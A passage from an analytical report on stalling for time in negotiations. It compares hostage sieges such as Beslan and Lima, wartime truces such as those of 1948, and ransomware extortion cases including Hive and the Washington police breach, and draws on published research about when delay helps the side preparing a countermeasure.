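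Officials never brought in the visitors he had asked for, which could have tested whether he would trade. The Los Angeles Times' *Critics Detail Missteps in School Crisis* reports that one of the two regional presidents had turned off his mobile phone. Aslakhanov spoke to the captors by telephone on the second day but could not fly to Beslan until the third, and he heard explosions as he landed. The president of North Ossetia was willing to go in, according to the expert report, but the crisis headquarters forbade it.

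The headquarters had a reason, since the four prominent visitors, two of them heads of regional governments, might have become hostages too. But Aushev had walked in and out unharmed on the second afternoon, which was some evidence that the captors would let a visitor leave safely. Maskhadov was another possibility. IWPR's *Basayev and Maskhadov Under Pressure* reports that his representatives condemned the attack and offered to mediate. At about noon on the last day, an hour before the gymnasium exploded, the president of North Ossetia told the headquarters that he had reached some sort of agreement with Maskhadov's envoy in London. Some sources say the agreement might have brought Maskhadov to Beslan.

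### Negotiating without the checklist

Dolnik and Fitzgerald also criticize negotiators' training more broadly. The FBI and other agencies use a list of characteristics to judge whether an incident is negotiable, but Dolnik's *Negotiating Beslan Beyond* says that many of the assumptions behind current practice do not fit sieges like this one. Almost none of the world's trained negotiators have had any contact with a terrorist siege. A later article, *Negotiating hostage crises with the new terrorists* (Dolnik and Fitzgerald, 2011), describes large teams of captors who are willing to die, able to fight off a rescue, and familiar with the negotiators' and rescuers' "playbook".

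The 2008 book still advises police to talk to such captors, but to spend less effort on trading and more on influencing how they think. Negotiators can do this by asking for the captors' reasons in detail and acknowledging any fair grievance while rejecting what they have done about it. The book advises against merely stalling with a good-cop, bad-cop routine, and recommends looking for real ways to meet the more legitimate grievances without making reckless concessions.

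This advice has a practical advantage whether or not the captors' grievances are fair. A captor who knows the routine will recognise an invented delay, and the negotiator then has nothing left to offer him. Arranging a real visit or statement also takes time, so the police still gain some hours, and a suspicious captor who checks will find that the offer is genuine.

Negotiating for time requires the state to have something it is willing to give. The Russian expert report held that the demands in Basayev's letter threatened the constitution and the country's territory, and so could not be negotiated. Smaller matters, such as who came to the school, were open to discussion, but officials hardly tried them at Beslan, so we cannot tell whether they would have been enough.

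Dolnik and Fitzgerald also warn that hostage-takers learn from the response to each earlier siege. In Moscow, the FSB's director promised the captors their lives if they let the hostages go, and the next morning soldiers shot unconscious female captors. This did not break his promise, since the captors had not released everyone, but anyone planning the attack on Beslan could reasonably have concluded that they were unlikely to be taken alive.

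## Talks and truces used to rearm in wars between states

If two states at war stop fighting for a month, both can recruit soldiers, repair aircraft and buy weapons, so each has a reason to stall and to suspect the other of stalling. Nobody could reinforce the captors at Beslan once the siege began, but states at war can rarely cut each other off so completely.

### Negotiating without wanting an agreement

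The political scientist Eric Min distinguishes sincere from insincere wartime negotiation in *A Theory of Wartime Negotiations*, the first chapter of his book *Words of War* (2025). Negotiation is sincere if the parties want an agreement, even if they fail to reach one. It is insincere if at least one of them is talking for some other purpose, which may be to avoid an agreement. Feigned bargaining is insincere in this sense, but stalling need not be. Min treats the two as ideal types and thinks a government can move from one to the other within a single war.

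The idea is older than his book. Fred Iklé, in *How Nations Negotiate* (1964), and later Paul Pillar wrote about the "side-effects" of talks, meaning consequences unrelated to reaching an agreement. Iklé noticed that governments hate to refuse even pointless negotiations, because their allies and voters may think badly of them for it. Such governments value negotiating "as the Pharisee values prayer", because others see them do it.

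Min concentrates on two side effects of talks, which can deflect pressure and blame and can give an army time to mobilise. Both improve a state's outside option, which in a war is usually to resume fighting. In many theoretical models, the war resumes exactly where it stopped if talks fail. Min thinks it often resumes on different terms, because a state may have far more resources than it has managed to bring to the front.

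But asking for talks is risky because the enemy may take it as a sign of weakness. In December 1877, after losing the fortress town of Plevna to Russia, the Ottoman government told the European powers that the time had come for both sides to accept peace "without affecting their dignity". Five days later it sent a second note saying it was not asking as a defeated state. Russian troops reached Constantinople by the end of January.

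### Ninety-two wars, day by day

Min recorded negotiations and battles for each day of 92 wars between 1823 and 2003 to find out how often governments talk during wars and what happens next. His second chapter, *Quantifying Two Centuries of War*, defines a day of negotiation as one on which official representatives of both sides exchange or consider offers to end the fighting, directly or through a mediator. An informal conversation in a corridor at the United Nations does not count. A short break does not end a round of talks if the parties have agreed when to meet again. Min used more than 350 sources and recorded over 1,700 battles, according to the UCLA International Institute.

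The warring states were negotiating on 17 per cent of the 36,834 days. Min counts 189 rounds of talks, about a quarter of which ended the war. (His chapters give slightly different counts of the failures, from 137 to 143.) The talks ended the war in 34 per cent of the rounds that the warring states sought themselves, compared with 15 per cent of those that outsiders pressed on them.

The next chapter, *Fighting to Talk*, compares wars before and after 1945. The last two rows of the table use a measure of how far the previous sixty days of battles had favoured one side.

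| | Before 1945 | After 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Days of war with negotiations | 11% | 28% |
| Rounds of talks | 116 | 73 |
| Rounds that came from outside pressure | 23% | 67% |
| Rise in the chance that talks start, for each extra unit of battlefield imbalance | 15% | 9%, not statistically significant |
| Rise in the chance that talks end the war, for each extra unit | 27% | More than 120%, with a wide margin of error |

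Talks became more common after 1945 but "far less predictive of war termination", according to an earlier article, *Talking While Fighting* (Min 2020). Outside pressure seems to explain most of the difference. Compared with a day without talks, a day of talks raised the odds of the war ending by a factor of about 12 if the warring states had sought the talks themselves, and about 3 if outsiders had pressed them to talk.

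Min explains this by the risk of looking weak. A government that must ask for talks itself will usually do so only when it badly needs peace. If the United Nations or a powerful ally is demanding talks, the government can say it is obliging them, and it may lose support if it refuses. It can then agree to talks with little risk of looking weak, whether it wants peace or a month to rearm. Fewer governments use talks to rearm when the battlefield shows a clear trend, because a state that keeps losing can expect less from a pause.

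Another possible explanation is that mediators take on the hardest wars and so fail more often. Min replies that outsiders did not wait for hopeless cases. Of 151 attempts to intervene diplomatically after 1945, about half came in the first third of the war, and attempts were no more common when the issues were more serious. This evidence weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a war can be very hard to settle in its first weeks, before either side has learned what it can win. Min himself thinks that many outside efforts come too early.

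### Judging sincerity by results

Min admits that he cannot observe what governments intended. He can safely call talks sincere only in retrospect, if they ended the war. Talks that failed may have been a trick or a sincere attempt at peace. In July 1919, Polish and Soviet delegates met and failed to agree. Judged by that result alone, they could have been stalling, but they arranged to meet again in secret, which suggests that both sides wanted a settlement.

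Success is also an imperfect test of sincerity, since a government might start talking to gain time and then find that it likes the terms. The test can also make reasoning circular. If researchers call talks sincere because they succeeded, they cannot use those talks to show that sincere ones succeed more often.

Min's separate record of who wanted the talks is useful because a researcher can establish who wanted them without knowing how they ended. But it measures the pressure to negotiate, not what the warring states intended. In 1906, for example, the United States and Mexico pressed Guatemala, El Salvador and Honduras into talks that ended their war within a day. Even the basic facts about wars are open to dispute. *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007* found that more than 30 per cent of the 95 wars in a widely used list either needed corrections to their participants, initiator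 or outcome, or did not qualify as wars.

In *Talking to Fight*, Min compares the fighting in the sixty days before each failed round of talks with the fighting in the sixty days after it. The fighting tended to shift in favour of the state that had been attacked, especially after the first failed round. An attacker chooses when to start the war and can prepare for it, so a pause gives the other side a chance to catch up. To check that the shift was not just due to the passage of time, Min inserted imaginary rounds of talks at random dates and found no similar effect.

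One finding fits Min's theory less well. Battles were 43 per cent less frequent during talks that the warring states had sought, but only 6 per cent less frequent during talks that outsiders had pressed on them. If outside pressure produces the talks that armies use to rearm, one would expect a larger drop in fighting during those talks. A formal truce can bring such a drop, as it did in the war that Min uses as his main example.

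### The truces of 1948

On 15 May 1948, hours after Israel came into being, Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Syria attacked it. Only three-fifths of Israel's fighters were armed, and it had no field guns, while the Arab armies had at least 150. By early June Arab forces occupied about a third of the land that the United Nations had proposed for the Jewish state, but they were tired too. Jordan had no reserves left and was running short of arms.

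Israel and the Arab governments both wanted a rest from the fighting, but neither side could easily ask for one. Min explains in *Fighting Words in the First Arab-Israeli War* that by asking, the Arab governments would have recognised a state they hoped to eliminate, while Israel was afraid of looking weak. Folke Bernadotte, a Swedish diplomat serving as United Nations mediator, gave them an excuse to stop. After less than two weeks of travelling between capitals, he presented terms they could only accept or reject, and a four-week truce began on 11 June.

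Bernadotte, the UN mediator, insisted that neither side should gain a military advantage from the 1948 truce between Israel and the Arab states. The Security Council also banned arms sales to all of them. These limits were poorly enforced, with few observers and reports of more than five hundred violations.

Both sides used the truce to strengthen their forces. Iraq sent arms to the front disguised as food and clothing and raised its force there to 10,000. Egypt repaired its aircraft and brought in ammunition, and both Egypt and Syria recruited heavily. Israel gained more because it had more to organise. Its army was only two weeks old when the truce began, and Jewish immigrants, many of them veterans of the Second World War, were still arriving. By mid-July it had about 65,000 troops, compared with perhaps 30,000 in May. (Min also gives a figure of 19,000 for May, which may count only those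 with weapons.) One Israeli commander called the pause "dew from heaven". David Ben-Gurion, the prime minister, ordered more arms production and new fortified settlements, against the terms of the truce.

It is less clear how much imported weapons mattered. Min's account of the truce lists 50 million bullets, 25,000 rifles, 5,000 machine guns and numerous tanks, but says they reached Israel before the embargo began. So the truce cannot have brought them in, but it probably gave the army time to distribute them and train people to use them.

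Israel's opponents foresaw some of this. Iraq's chief of staff told his government that Israel would be much stronger after the truce, and on the truce's first day a British official in Haifa predicted that the Jews would use it to train and reorganise. Bernadotte, who was supposed to preserve the military balance, did not realise how far it had shifted. The Arab governments had accepted the truce because their own armies needed it, and they probably could not have stopped Israel from benefiting without giving up their own respite.

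On 30 June the Israeli cabinet considered attacking early and decided against it. Ben-Gurion expected the Arab states to reject Bernadotte's peace proposal and then be blamed for the renewed fighting. They rejected both the proposal and a longer truce, and Egypt attacked on 8 July, a day before the truce was due to end. Over the next ten days Israel took nearly 400 square miles and the Arab states about 30. But Israel failed to take Latrun, on the road to Jerusalem, or to recapture the ground it had lost in the city.

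The second truce began on 18 July, and this time the two sides wanted different things from it. Jordan's prime minister had told the other Arab leaders that his army was out of ammunition, and the Arab side now hoped to keep what it held. But on the second day of the truce Ben-Gurion asked his head of operations when the army would be ready to fight again. His question is much better evidence of insincerity than the failure of the talks, because it shows what he was planning during them. By October he had more than 90,000 troops. On the 15th, after provoking the Egyptians into firing first, Israel attacked in the south. It took most of the Negev desert and stopped in January 1949 after Britain threatened to intervene.

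Israel ended the war with 78 per cent of Palestine, compared with 56 per cent under the United Nations plan. About six thousand of its people had died, and hundreds of thousands of Arabs had become refugees. Min concedes that Israel might have grown stronger without any truces, since it had already ordered weapons and immigrants would have kept coming. But in May and June it had been using up soldiers and ammunition as they arrived, and the first truce let it build up both for four weeks. The Arab states had fewer unused resources to draw on during that time.

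### Talking and fighting in Korea

In the Korean War, neither side would give the other a pause in which to rearm. When armistice talks opened in July 1951, the American-led United Nations Command and its opponents, North Korea and China, agreed to keep fighting during the talks. Stalin had opposed talks in December 1950 because he thought the Americans would use them to "win time". American officials also opposed them that month, because their army was retreating and they expected the enemy to treat any offer to talk as a plea for peace.

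The Korean armistice talks lasted two years and took more than seven hundred meetings. Min's *The “Talking War” in Korea* compares daily military reports with a computer classification of how sincere the delegates' words were in the full transcripts. Both delegations spent more time on the practical details of an armistice when recent fighting had favoured one side, and returned to accusations and propaganda when it was indecisive. Sincerity rose and fell throughout the talks instead of growing steadily until the armistice of July 1953.

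A method that looks for detailed, businesslike discussion as a sign of sincerity avoids judging talks by how they ended, but a clever staller might fool it. According to Min, India spent weeks in 1962 asking for technical clarifications of a Chinese peace proposal while remobilising its troops. The method would probably have rated those questions as sincere.

### Refusing to talk

A government that expects its opponent to stall can refuse to negotiate. During the Falklands War of 1982, a BBC interviewer asked Margaret Thatcher why she did not want to talk to Argentina. She answered that talks would let the Argentinians "carry on negotiations on and on and on" while it became harder for Britain to use force (quoted in *Time to Stop Talking*, the conclusion of Min's book). Argentina already held the islands, and Britain was fighting far from home with the southern winter approaching.

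The American secretary of state, the president of Peru and the head of the United Nations all pressed for mediation, and after about a month both sides gave in and held some perfunctory talks. Thatcher later complained of pressure "to negotiate for the sake of negotiation". Talks probably did Britain less harm while its forces were still on their way, since it could not have landed anyone yet. The war ended when British forces retook the islands.

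In October 2022 the Ukrainian government rejected Moscow's call for a ceasefire and new talks, discounting the request entirely. It feared that Russia wanted time to conscript soldiers, replace its supplies and prepare another offensive, and Min reports that Russian sources later confirmed that this was the aim.

Mastro and Siegel (2023) argue in *Talking to the Enemy* that states also refuse to talk because they fear the enemy will read willingness to talk as weakness and fight harder. They report that talks never took place in almost 60 per cent of wars between states since the Second World War. They count only direct talks without preconditions, which probably explains why negotiation looks rarer in their work than in Min's.

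Their simpler model shows how strong this fear can be. Suppose A and B are fighting over something worth 1. A would win with probability *p*, and further fighting would reduce B's payoff by *c*, an amount A does not know. Continuing the war is therefore worth 1 − *p* − *c* to B. If B agrees to talk, looking weak reduces its payoff by *κ*, and A then makes a single offer that B can accept or reject.

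In an invented example, *p* is 0.5, *κ* is 0.02, and B agrees to talk only if its costs of fighting are at least 0.1. A B with costs of exactly 0.1 would expect 0.4 from fighting, so once B agrees to talk, A has no reason to offer more than that. After subtracting the 0.02 penalty for looking weak, this B would be left with 0.38, so it should have refused to talk. A can work this out, so it will assume that any B still willing to talk has higher costs, and will offer even less. The next most reluctant B will then refuse too. Any positive penalty for looking weak therefore prevents talks altogether, unless somebody is ready to give in for nothing.

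In their fuller model, Mastro and Siegel replace the fixed penalty for talking with the enemy's decision to escalate. A state can then risk talking if escalation would be too damaging for its enemy, or if the state has already shown that it can withstand escalation. This would explain why a government may refuse talks for months and accept them later without changing its aims.

Refusal was more realistic for Kyiv than it had been for the surrounded rebels in Lima. Ukraine had an army in the field and, without a ceasefire, could keep attacking the forces that Russia wanted time to rebuild.

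## Ransomware victims who play for time

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts files so that nobody can read them without a key, which the attackers offer to sell. A company attacked this way has no army to send in, but it may have backups. Restoring a large network without the key can take days or weeks, and some victims spend part of that time haggling over a price they may never pay. Because the haggling happens in writing and many of the chats have leaked, researchers can count things that nobody could count in the sieges at Lima or Beslan.

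### From the ransom note to the payment

The intruders usually copy valuable data before encrypting the network. They leave a note with a link to a private chat page, where they name a price. The victim asks for proof, and the gang decrypts a sample file or sends pictures of stolen documents. The two sides then bargain. If the victim pays, in cryptocurrency, the gang is supposed to hand over the decryption key and delete its copy of the data.

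*The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) divides a ransom negotiation into six stages. The gang decides whether to bargain or name a fixed price, and the victim decides whether to answer. The gang next decides whether to offer a discount, and then how large to make it. The victim pays or refuses, and the last stage covers what happens after a payment. Most victims drop out along the way. Of the 481 attacks on organisations in the study, 119 (about a quarter) ended in a payment.

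*“We wait, because we know you.” Inside the ransomware negotiation economics* (Hack and Wu, 2021), by two analysts at the security company Fox-IT, includes a chat that shows how a victim can stretch the middle stages. The gang wanted $13 million. The victim asked for sample files, then a list of files, then how the gang had arrived at the price, then what it would get for its money. It then said its leadership had to meet over the weekend, and the gang answered, "We wait." The victim eventually offered $300,000 and raised its offer in small steps, and the gang settled for $500,000. The paper presents this as a lesson in bargaining, but a police negotiator would also recognise the tactics of making small requests and deferring to bosses who are absent.

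### What the extra hours are for

Technicians first have to find out which systems the gang hit and whether the backups survived, since intruders often look for backups and destroy them. Before restoring anything, technicians also have to test that the surviving copies work, find out how the intruders got in, and shut them out. Two of the 481 victims restored their backups without fully cleaning their systems, and ransomware struck them again within days. They still recovered, but rushing had prolonged the outage.

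Paying does not remove the need for this work. Meurs and colleagues describe a service company that paid about €300,000 after two hours of talks, then waited two days for a working key. Its systems were down for nine days in all. Of the 119 victims who paid, three never got a key, and eight got one that at first worked badly or not at all. At least nine faced a second demand. One of them paid €10,000, then heard that this was the price per server and the whole bill was about €1.3 million. It had no backups, but it refused and spent at least €2.5 million on recovery instead.

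Victims with working backups were much less likely to pay than victims with none, while partial or ruined backups made no detectable difference. A victim therefore needs to test its backups early. If they are useless, more time may still help it negotiate a lower price or rebuild in part, but won't recover the old files.

Victims with working backups were also much less likely to negotiate in the first place. A company that can restore everything needs nothing from the gang, unless the gang has also stolen its data. Encryption is an unusual threat because the gang has already carried it out, and the files get no worse while technicians rebuild the network. A hostage-taker can still kill his hostages, so the police have to keep him talking.

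### Stolen data

A victim can restore encrypted files from a backup but cannot take back a copy that criminals already have. Paying doesn't reliably help either. Hack and Wu found companies whose files were still openly available online after they had paid, and a victim has no way to check that a gang has deleted every copy.

Stalling can only postpone publication, but the victim can use the delay to work out what the gang took, warn the people affected and change passwords. The delay helps more with stolen passwords, which are worthless once changed, than with medical records, which stay sensitive for as long as the patient lives.

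Stalling may become less useful over time if gangs rely more on threatening to publish stolen data, because backups don't protect against that. Google Cloud describes a possible shift in 2025 towards stealing data without encrypting anything, as better security and police action cut into the gangs' profits. (It also reports that gangs have begun to use AI in negotiations.) But the threat to publish may be weaker than it sounds. In the 481 attacks, from 2019 to 2023, victims whose data had been stolen were no more likely to pay than the others, once the researchers had allowed for backups, size and the course of the talks.

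### How gangs respond to stalling

Gangs usually respond to stalling with a countdown, after which they double the price or publish the data. One gang that Hack and Wu studied started the countdown only when somebody opened the link in the ransom note. Hack and Wu therefore advise companies to teach employees not to click on the link, so that managers can assess the damage before the countdown starts.

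Many of these deadlines are flexible. In almost all the cases involving that gang, it agreed to extend the timer as long as talks continued. One victim, already two days past the deadline on a $12 million demand, asked for at least another week. The gang agreed on condition that the victim pay $1 million within 24 hours, and threatened to double the price otherwise. The victim said it could not find the million, kept apologising and raising its offer slightly, and eventually paid $1.5 million. More recent chats look similar, and TechRadar's *This is a sales tactic* reports that deadlines were often bluffs.

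Gangs have a reason to be flexible about deadlines. A gang that publishes everything as soon as the deadline passes loses its best means of getting paid, much as a surrounded hostage-taker loses his leverage if he kills his hostages. Waiting does the gang little harm, although Hack and Wu note that gangs also like to close a deal and move on to the next target. Some gangs now charge a fee for extra time, so the victim can at least see what price they put on a delay.

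Gangs also seem to apply this pressure routinely. In *Preliminary Insights in the Language of Extortion in Ransomware Dialogues* (2026), Cerutti, Giacomin and colleagues used a language model to label each message in a public collection of chats by its purpose. Messages that stressed urgency were already common at the start of conversations, before most of the haggling. Gangs apparently expect victims to stall and do not wait to see whether a particular victim will.

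Gangs can also hurt the victim a little at a time. In the $13 million case, the gang flooded the victim's website with traffic to knock it offline until the victim started negotiating. Other gangs publish a sample of the stolen files and threaten to release the rest. These smaller steps let a gang punish delay without using up its main threat.

Gangs dislike outsiders in the talks. Nord Security, a company that sells security products, examined 246 leaked negotiations from 2020 to 2026. In *Ransomware Negotiations Mirror Aggressive Sales Tactics*, Underhill (2026) reports that victims who told the gang they had called the police often met more aggressive pressure. Only about seven victims (2.8 per cent) did so, which makes the finding weak, but it is still a reason for a victim to call the police without telling the gang.

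Victims who used professional negotiators got a median discount of 62.5 per cent, compared with 46.2 per cent for those who negotiated for themselves, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. Mondaq's *Cyber threat actor group Nitrogen unveils new countermeasure in ransom negotiations* reports that one gang, Nitrogen, tries to keep out unwelcome negotiators by blocking internet addresses it associates with earlier failed talks. This would presumably block a professional who stalled for one client and returned for another. Police negotiators rarely have this problem, because a hostage-taker has seldom met them before.

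### The Washington police

In late April 2021 a Russian-speaking gang called Babuk announced that it had broken into the network of the police department in Washington, D.C. Babuk had taken about 250 gigabytes of data, according to Gizmodo, including disciplinary files and intelligence on local gangs. It threatened to reveal the names of confidential informants, whom other criminals might then kill.

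A day after the first threat, the gang published details from background checks on several officers, including their past drug use, their finances and, in at least one case, past sexual abuse. Suderman (2021), in *Ransomware gang threatens release of D.C. police department records over payment negotiations*, reports that experts had not seen such aggressive tactics used against a police force before.

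About two weeks later the talks collapsed. On the evening of Monday 10 May, Babuk wrote on its website that the talks had "reached a dead end" because the police had offered too little. On Tuesday it released the personnel files of more than twenty officers, which the department confirmed, according to WTOP's *Ransomware gang releases personnel records of more than 20 DC police officers* (2021). It also posted screenshots of what looked like the negotiation, in which the gang asks for $4 million and the police offer $100,000. WHDH's *Ransomware group follows through on threat to release personnel files* describes the $100,000 as a final offer and reports that the gang threatened to release everything unless the department raised its offer within one more day.

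Nobody outside the talks could confirm that the screenshots were genuine, and a gang that publishes its own negotiations has an interest in how they look. If they are, the demand was forty times the offer. In the successful chats, the victim usually kept raising its offer, even if only by $50,000 at a time, so the gang could believe that waiting would bring a little more money. By calling $100,000 its final offer, the department would have removed that reason to wait.

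It is not clear that the police were stalling. They may have sincerely offered all they were willing to pay. The two weeks could not have given them a way to stop Babuk from carrying out its main threat, because it already had the files. But the department could have used the time to warn its informants and move those in most danger, which would have made the threat much weaker. That was probably the best use of any time the talks gained, and it didn't depend on reaching a deal.

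### Does the delay itself help?

No published study has directly measured whether stalling helps ransomware victims. Researchers would need to compare victims who stalled with similar victims who did not, and see who recovered sooner, paid less or had less data published. The existing studies mostly count what happened in the talks.

Meurs and colleagues come closest. They combined attacks reported to the police, where one of them works, with the files of a firm that helps victims recover. For each attack, they recorded how many days the negotiation lasted and estimated how this and other factors were related to each later stage. In longer negotiations, the gang was more likely to offer a discount and the victim was less likely to pay. The size of the discount rose only slightly with time, and the increase was not quite statistically significant.

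Longer talks may end in refusal more often because victims who won't pay take longer to say so, rather than because stalling helps. If five victims settle within three days, and five others who never intend to pay let the talks drift for two weeks, longer talks will be associated with refusal even if the delay changed nobody's mind. The researchers list stalling, mistrust, slow decisions by lawyers and managers, and disagreement as possible reasons for the pattern.

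They also examined 237 published chats from 23 gangs, and here length had the opposite relationship to payment.

| Messages exchanged | Negotiations | Gang gave a discount | Victim paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 43 | 0% | 0% |
| 11–25 | 44 | 22.7% | 4.5% |
| 26–50 | 65 | 46.2% | 20.0% |
| 51–100 | 63 | 73.0% | 44.4% |
| More than 100 | 22 | 86.4% | 45.5% |

The two results are compatible because days and messages measure different things. A victim who goes quiet for a week adds seven days and no messages. A victim who has decided to pay has to test the key, buy cryptocurrency and send a trial transfer, which all produce messages, so the number of messages is partly a result of the decision to pay. Days are the better measure for someone who wants to stall, although the data on days come from a different set of attacks.

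The other studies deal less with time. The criminologist David Décary-Hétu also found that longer conversations were more likely to end in payment, and that gangs' first demands averaged about three times the final price. These results are less certain because they come from an AI-written review of his 2025 conference talk, *Nice to meet you! That will be 20 million please*. The review gives 195 conversations and about 6,300 messages, whereas his abstract gives 133 and more than 7,000. For *Understanding Transactional Uncertainty In Ransomware*, Hoevel (2026) read 107 chats to find out what each side was unsure of. For example, gangs did not know how much the data was worth to the victim, and victims did not know whether the gang would come back and demand more money. A victim who stalls benefits from the gang's uncertainty, but Hoevel did not try to measure by how much.

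Hack and Wu had the largest collection, but it is now old. Their first set contained 681 negotiations from 2019, of which 17 per cent ended in payment, averaging about $400,000. Their second set contained only 30, from late 2020 and early 2021, and their finding about extended timers comes from these. They say stalling may be effective for a company that wants to keep its data from leaking while it rebuilds, but they support this with examples rather than a comparison.

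The advice in 2026 is much the same. Nord Security's researcher Mantas Sabeckis says that every hour gained goes into recovery, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Why ransomware resilience is replacing negotiation*, recommends using talks to gain time for technical work. Neither has published a measurement of the benefit. Sabeckis also says that gangs often cut the price by 25 to 70 per cent early on for companies that respond quickly, so a victim that intends to pay might lose money by waiting. Meurs and colleagues' finding about longer talks suggests the opposite, and nobody has tested the two claims against each other.

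These studies also corroborate each other less than their similar results suggest. Nord Security found that 25.6 per cent of negotiations ended in payment, and Ransomware.live's *Negotiation Analytics* gives 27.7 per cent of 278. But Meurs and colleagues and Décary-Hétu both took their chats from Ransomware.live, and the leaked chats that Nord Security used probably overlap with them. None of these collections includes victims who restored their systems without ever opening the chat, so the clearest successes are missing.

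The main argument for delay is therefore that technicians need hours to restore a server, and a gang that has agreed to wait until Monday probably won't publish the data on Saturday.

### Inside Hive

Waiting may also help a victim when somebody else has the decryption key. The Hive gang rented its ransomware to other criminals, who kept 80 per cent of each ransom. From June 2021 it attacked more than 1,500 victims, many of them hospitals and schools, in over 80 countries, and it took more than $100 million in its first year.

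In late July 2022, FBI agents from Tampa got into the network of the ransomware gang Hive and stayed there for seven months. *Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Delivers Remarks* calls the operation a "21st century cyber stakeout". Access to the operators' control panel let the agents see whom Hive was attacking and obtain the decryption keys, which they secretly passed to victims. The Record's *We hacked the hackers* reports that the FBI gave more than 300 keys to organisations then under attack and over 1,000 to earlier victims.

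*Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Delivers Remarks* lists three victims that avoided paying ransoms: a Texas school district ($5 million), a Louisiana hospital ($3 million) and a food services company ($10 million). On the night of 25 January 2023, the authorities seized two servers in Los Angeles and took over Hive's websites. They announced no arrests.

The FBI prepared a countermeasure while Hive's extortion continued, although it was not stalling in the strict sense because it was not negotiating with the gang. Its work made the victims' own delays more valuable. A hospital that kept the gang talking for another day might receive from the FBI, for free, the key it would have bought if it had paid within hours. Only about a fifth of Hive's victims had reported the attack, but agents watching the control panel could find some of the others themselves.

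Hive's operators apparently did not notice for months that their victims were getting help. Most ransomware victims never pay anyway, which probably made the help harder to notice, since a school district that stopped answering would have looked like any other victim refusing to pay.

Keeping the operation secret let Hive's affiliates go on attacking people. Garland mentioned a victim in California attacked at the end of December and one in Florida attacked about 15 days before the announcement. Fortune (2023) reports that the agents used their position to stop some attacks before the victims lost their files. Shutting Hive down in August would have prevented later attacks, but it would also have ended the supply of keys, and the affiliates could have moved to another gang.

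In 2021 the FBI obtained the key for a large attack by another gang, REvil, on customers of the software company Kaseya, but kept it from the victims for three weeks. The FBI's director, Christopher Wray, told lawmakers that the delay was partly because the bureau had to check the key for malicious code. SC Media reports that Hive's victims, by contrast, sometimes received keys within hours. Kaseya's customers could not have known that it was worth holding out for three weeks, and a victim who stalls today cannot know whether anyone has its key.

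The Justice Department describes the roughly $130 million that officials say was saved as ransom "demanded", but most victims pay nothing or get a discount. If Hive's victims had behaved like those in Nord Security's chats, where about a quarter paid, at a little under half the asking price, they would have paid roughly $14 million. That estimate is rough, and it leaves out the cost of the days or weeks that a hospital would have spent without its records.

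The keys also solved only half the problem. Hive's affiliates stole data before they encrypted anything, and the FBI could not give that back.

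## When stalling has worked

Extra time helped Hive's victims recover their files but did little about the stolen data. Delay was also more useful in some of the sieges and wars than in others. Some governments used it to prepare a countermeasure, which is anything that removes the threat, such as a rescue force or restored backups. Others gained hours or weeks but had no good use for them.

In the table, "captor" includes criminal gangs and enemy states.

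| Case | Delay | What was prepared | Did the captor suspect? | What the captor did with the time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich, 1972 | Most of a day | An ambush, badly | Unclear | Postponed the deadline, moved to an airfield | All nine hostages died |
| Entebbe, 1976 | Just under 60 hours | A rehearsed raid | No sign of it | Released many hostages | 102 freed, four dead |
| Schleyer, 1977 | 43 days | A search that never found him | Yes | Moved him abroad | The kidnappers killed him |
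| Mogadishu, 1977 | Perhaps ten hours | An assault on the plane | No sign of it | Untied the hostages and waited | Everyone still held on board survived |
| London, 1980 | Six days | Entry by roof and windows | Yes | Moved hostages, killed one | 19 of the remaining 20 freed |
| Lima, 1996–97 | 126 days | Tunnels and a full-size replica | Yes | Laid mines, suspended talks | One hostage died in the raid |
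| Waco, 1993 | 51 days | Tear gas, an option since week one | Unclear | Let 35 people leave, then kept postponing | 75 died on the last day |
| Moscow, 2002 | 56 hours | Gas and an assault, but poor medical care | Unclear | Released some hostages, shot others | About 130 hostages died |
| Beslan, 2004 | 52 hours | An assault that was not ready | Expected one | Withheld water, guarded the bombs | More than 330 died |
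| Sydney, 2014 | 17 hours | An entry plan that nobody approved | Unclear | Grew angrier | Two hostages died |
| First truce of 1948 | Four weeks | A much larger Israeli army | Yes | Rearmed too, but gained less | Israel won ground |
| Washington police, 2021 | Two weeks | Nothing that could recover the files | Unclear | Published samples | The gang released more files |
| Hive, 2022–23 | Seven months | Decryption keys | Apparently not | Kept attacking | Over 1,300 victims got keys |

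Neither the length of the delay nor the other side's suspicion explains the results. Ten hours were enough at Mogadishu, while 51 days were not enough at Waco. The captors in London and Lima expected a rescue, and Iraq's chief of staff foresaw how Israel would use the truce, but in all three cases the delay helped the side that was preparing.

### What the useful delays had in common

In the successful rescues, the rescuers could do something at the end that they could not have done at the start. The Israeli army had no workable plan on the Thursday of the Entebbe crisis but had rehearsed one by Saturday. The soldiers in London learned about the steel door in time to choose the roof instead. At Waco, by contrast, the FBI ended up with a slower version of an idea from the first week. In Sydney, the tactical team wrote a plan, but it was of little use without a commander's approval. Preparations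 also have to cover what happens after the assault. In Moscow, the Russian forces used gas that disabled the captors, but they had no adequate way to treat the other people who breathed it.

The delay must also help the captor less than it helps the other side. In a police siege, containment usually ensures this. There was no containment at Entebbe, where more hijackers joined the first four and Ugandan troops guarded the airport. But the hijackers stayed in a building that the Israeli army knew and could copy for a rehearsal. In the Schleyer case, the police didn't know where he was being held, so they could neither surround the place nor rehearse a rescue. In a war, both sides grow stronger during a truce, so it favours the side that gains strength faster.

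Delay works better when the harm grows slowly. Encrypted files don't deteriorate while talks go on, though each day without its records hurts a hospital. At Beslan, children were having seizures by the third morning. Another week of talks on the same terms would have killed many of them even if nobody had fired a shot.

Stalling also works better when the captor would lose something by carrying out his threat. The prospect of loss restrained most of the surrounded gunmen, and it gives ransomware gangs a reason to extend their deadlines. It doesn't restrain a captor who welcomes death, and it is less reliable when the captor can carry out the threat in instalments. The gang that attacked the Washington police could publish a few files and keep the rest, and the gunmen in London could kill one hostage and still have 20.

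Finally, it must be possible to hide the preparations, at least in part. Partial secrecy was enough in Lima, where the rebels knew about a tunnel but not which afternoon the commandos would use it. Israel could rehearse more than two thousand miles from the hijackers. Secrecy was harder for the police in London, who were working on the other side of a wall from the hostage-takers.

These five conditions come from the same thirteen cases they are meant to explain, and it is easy to fit that many conditions to so few cases in hindsight. Some of the successes also lack one of the five. The most necessary condition looks to be a countermeasure that improves during the delay, because every successful rescue had one. But a siege can also end in surrender, in which case the police may never need their rescue plan.

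### When to stop waiting

Even a useful delay can last too long. A simple model, devised for this report as an illustration, shows how the conditions trade off.

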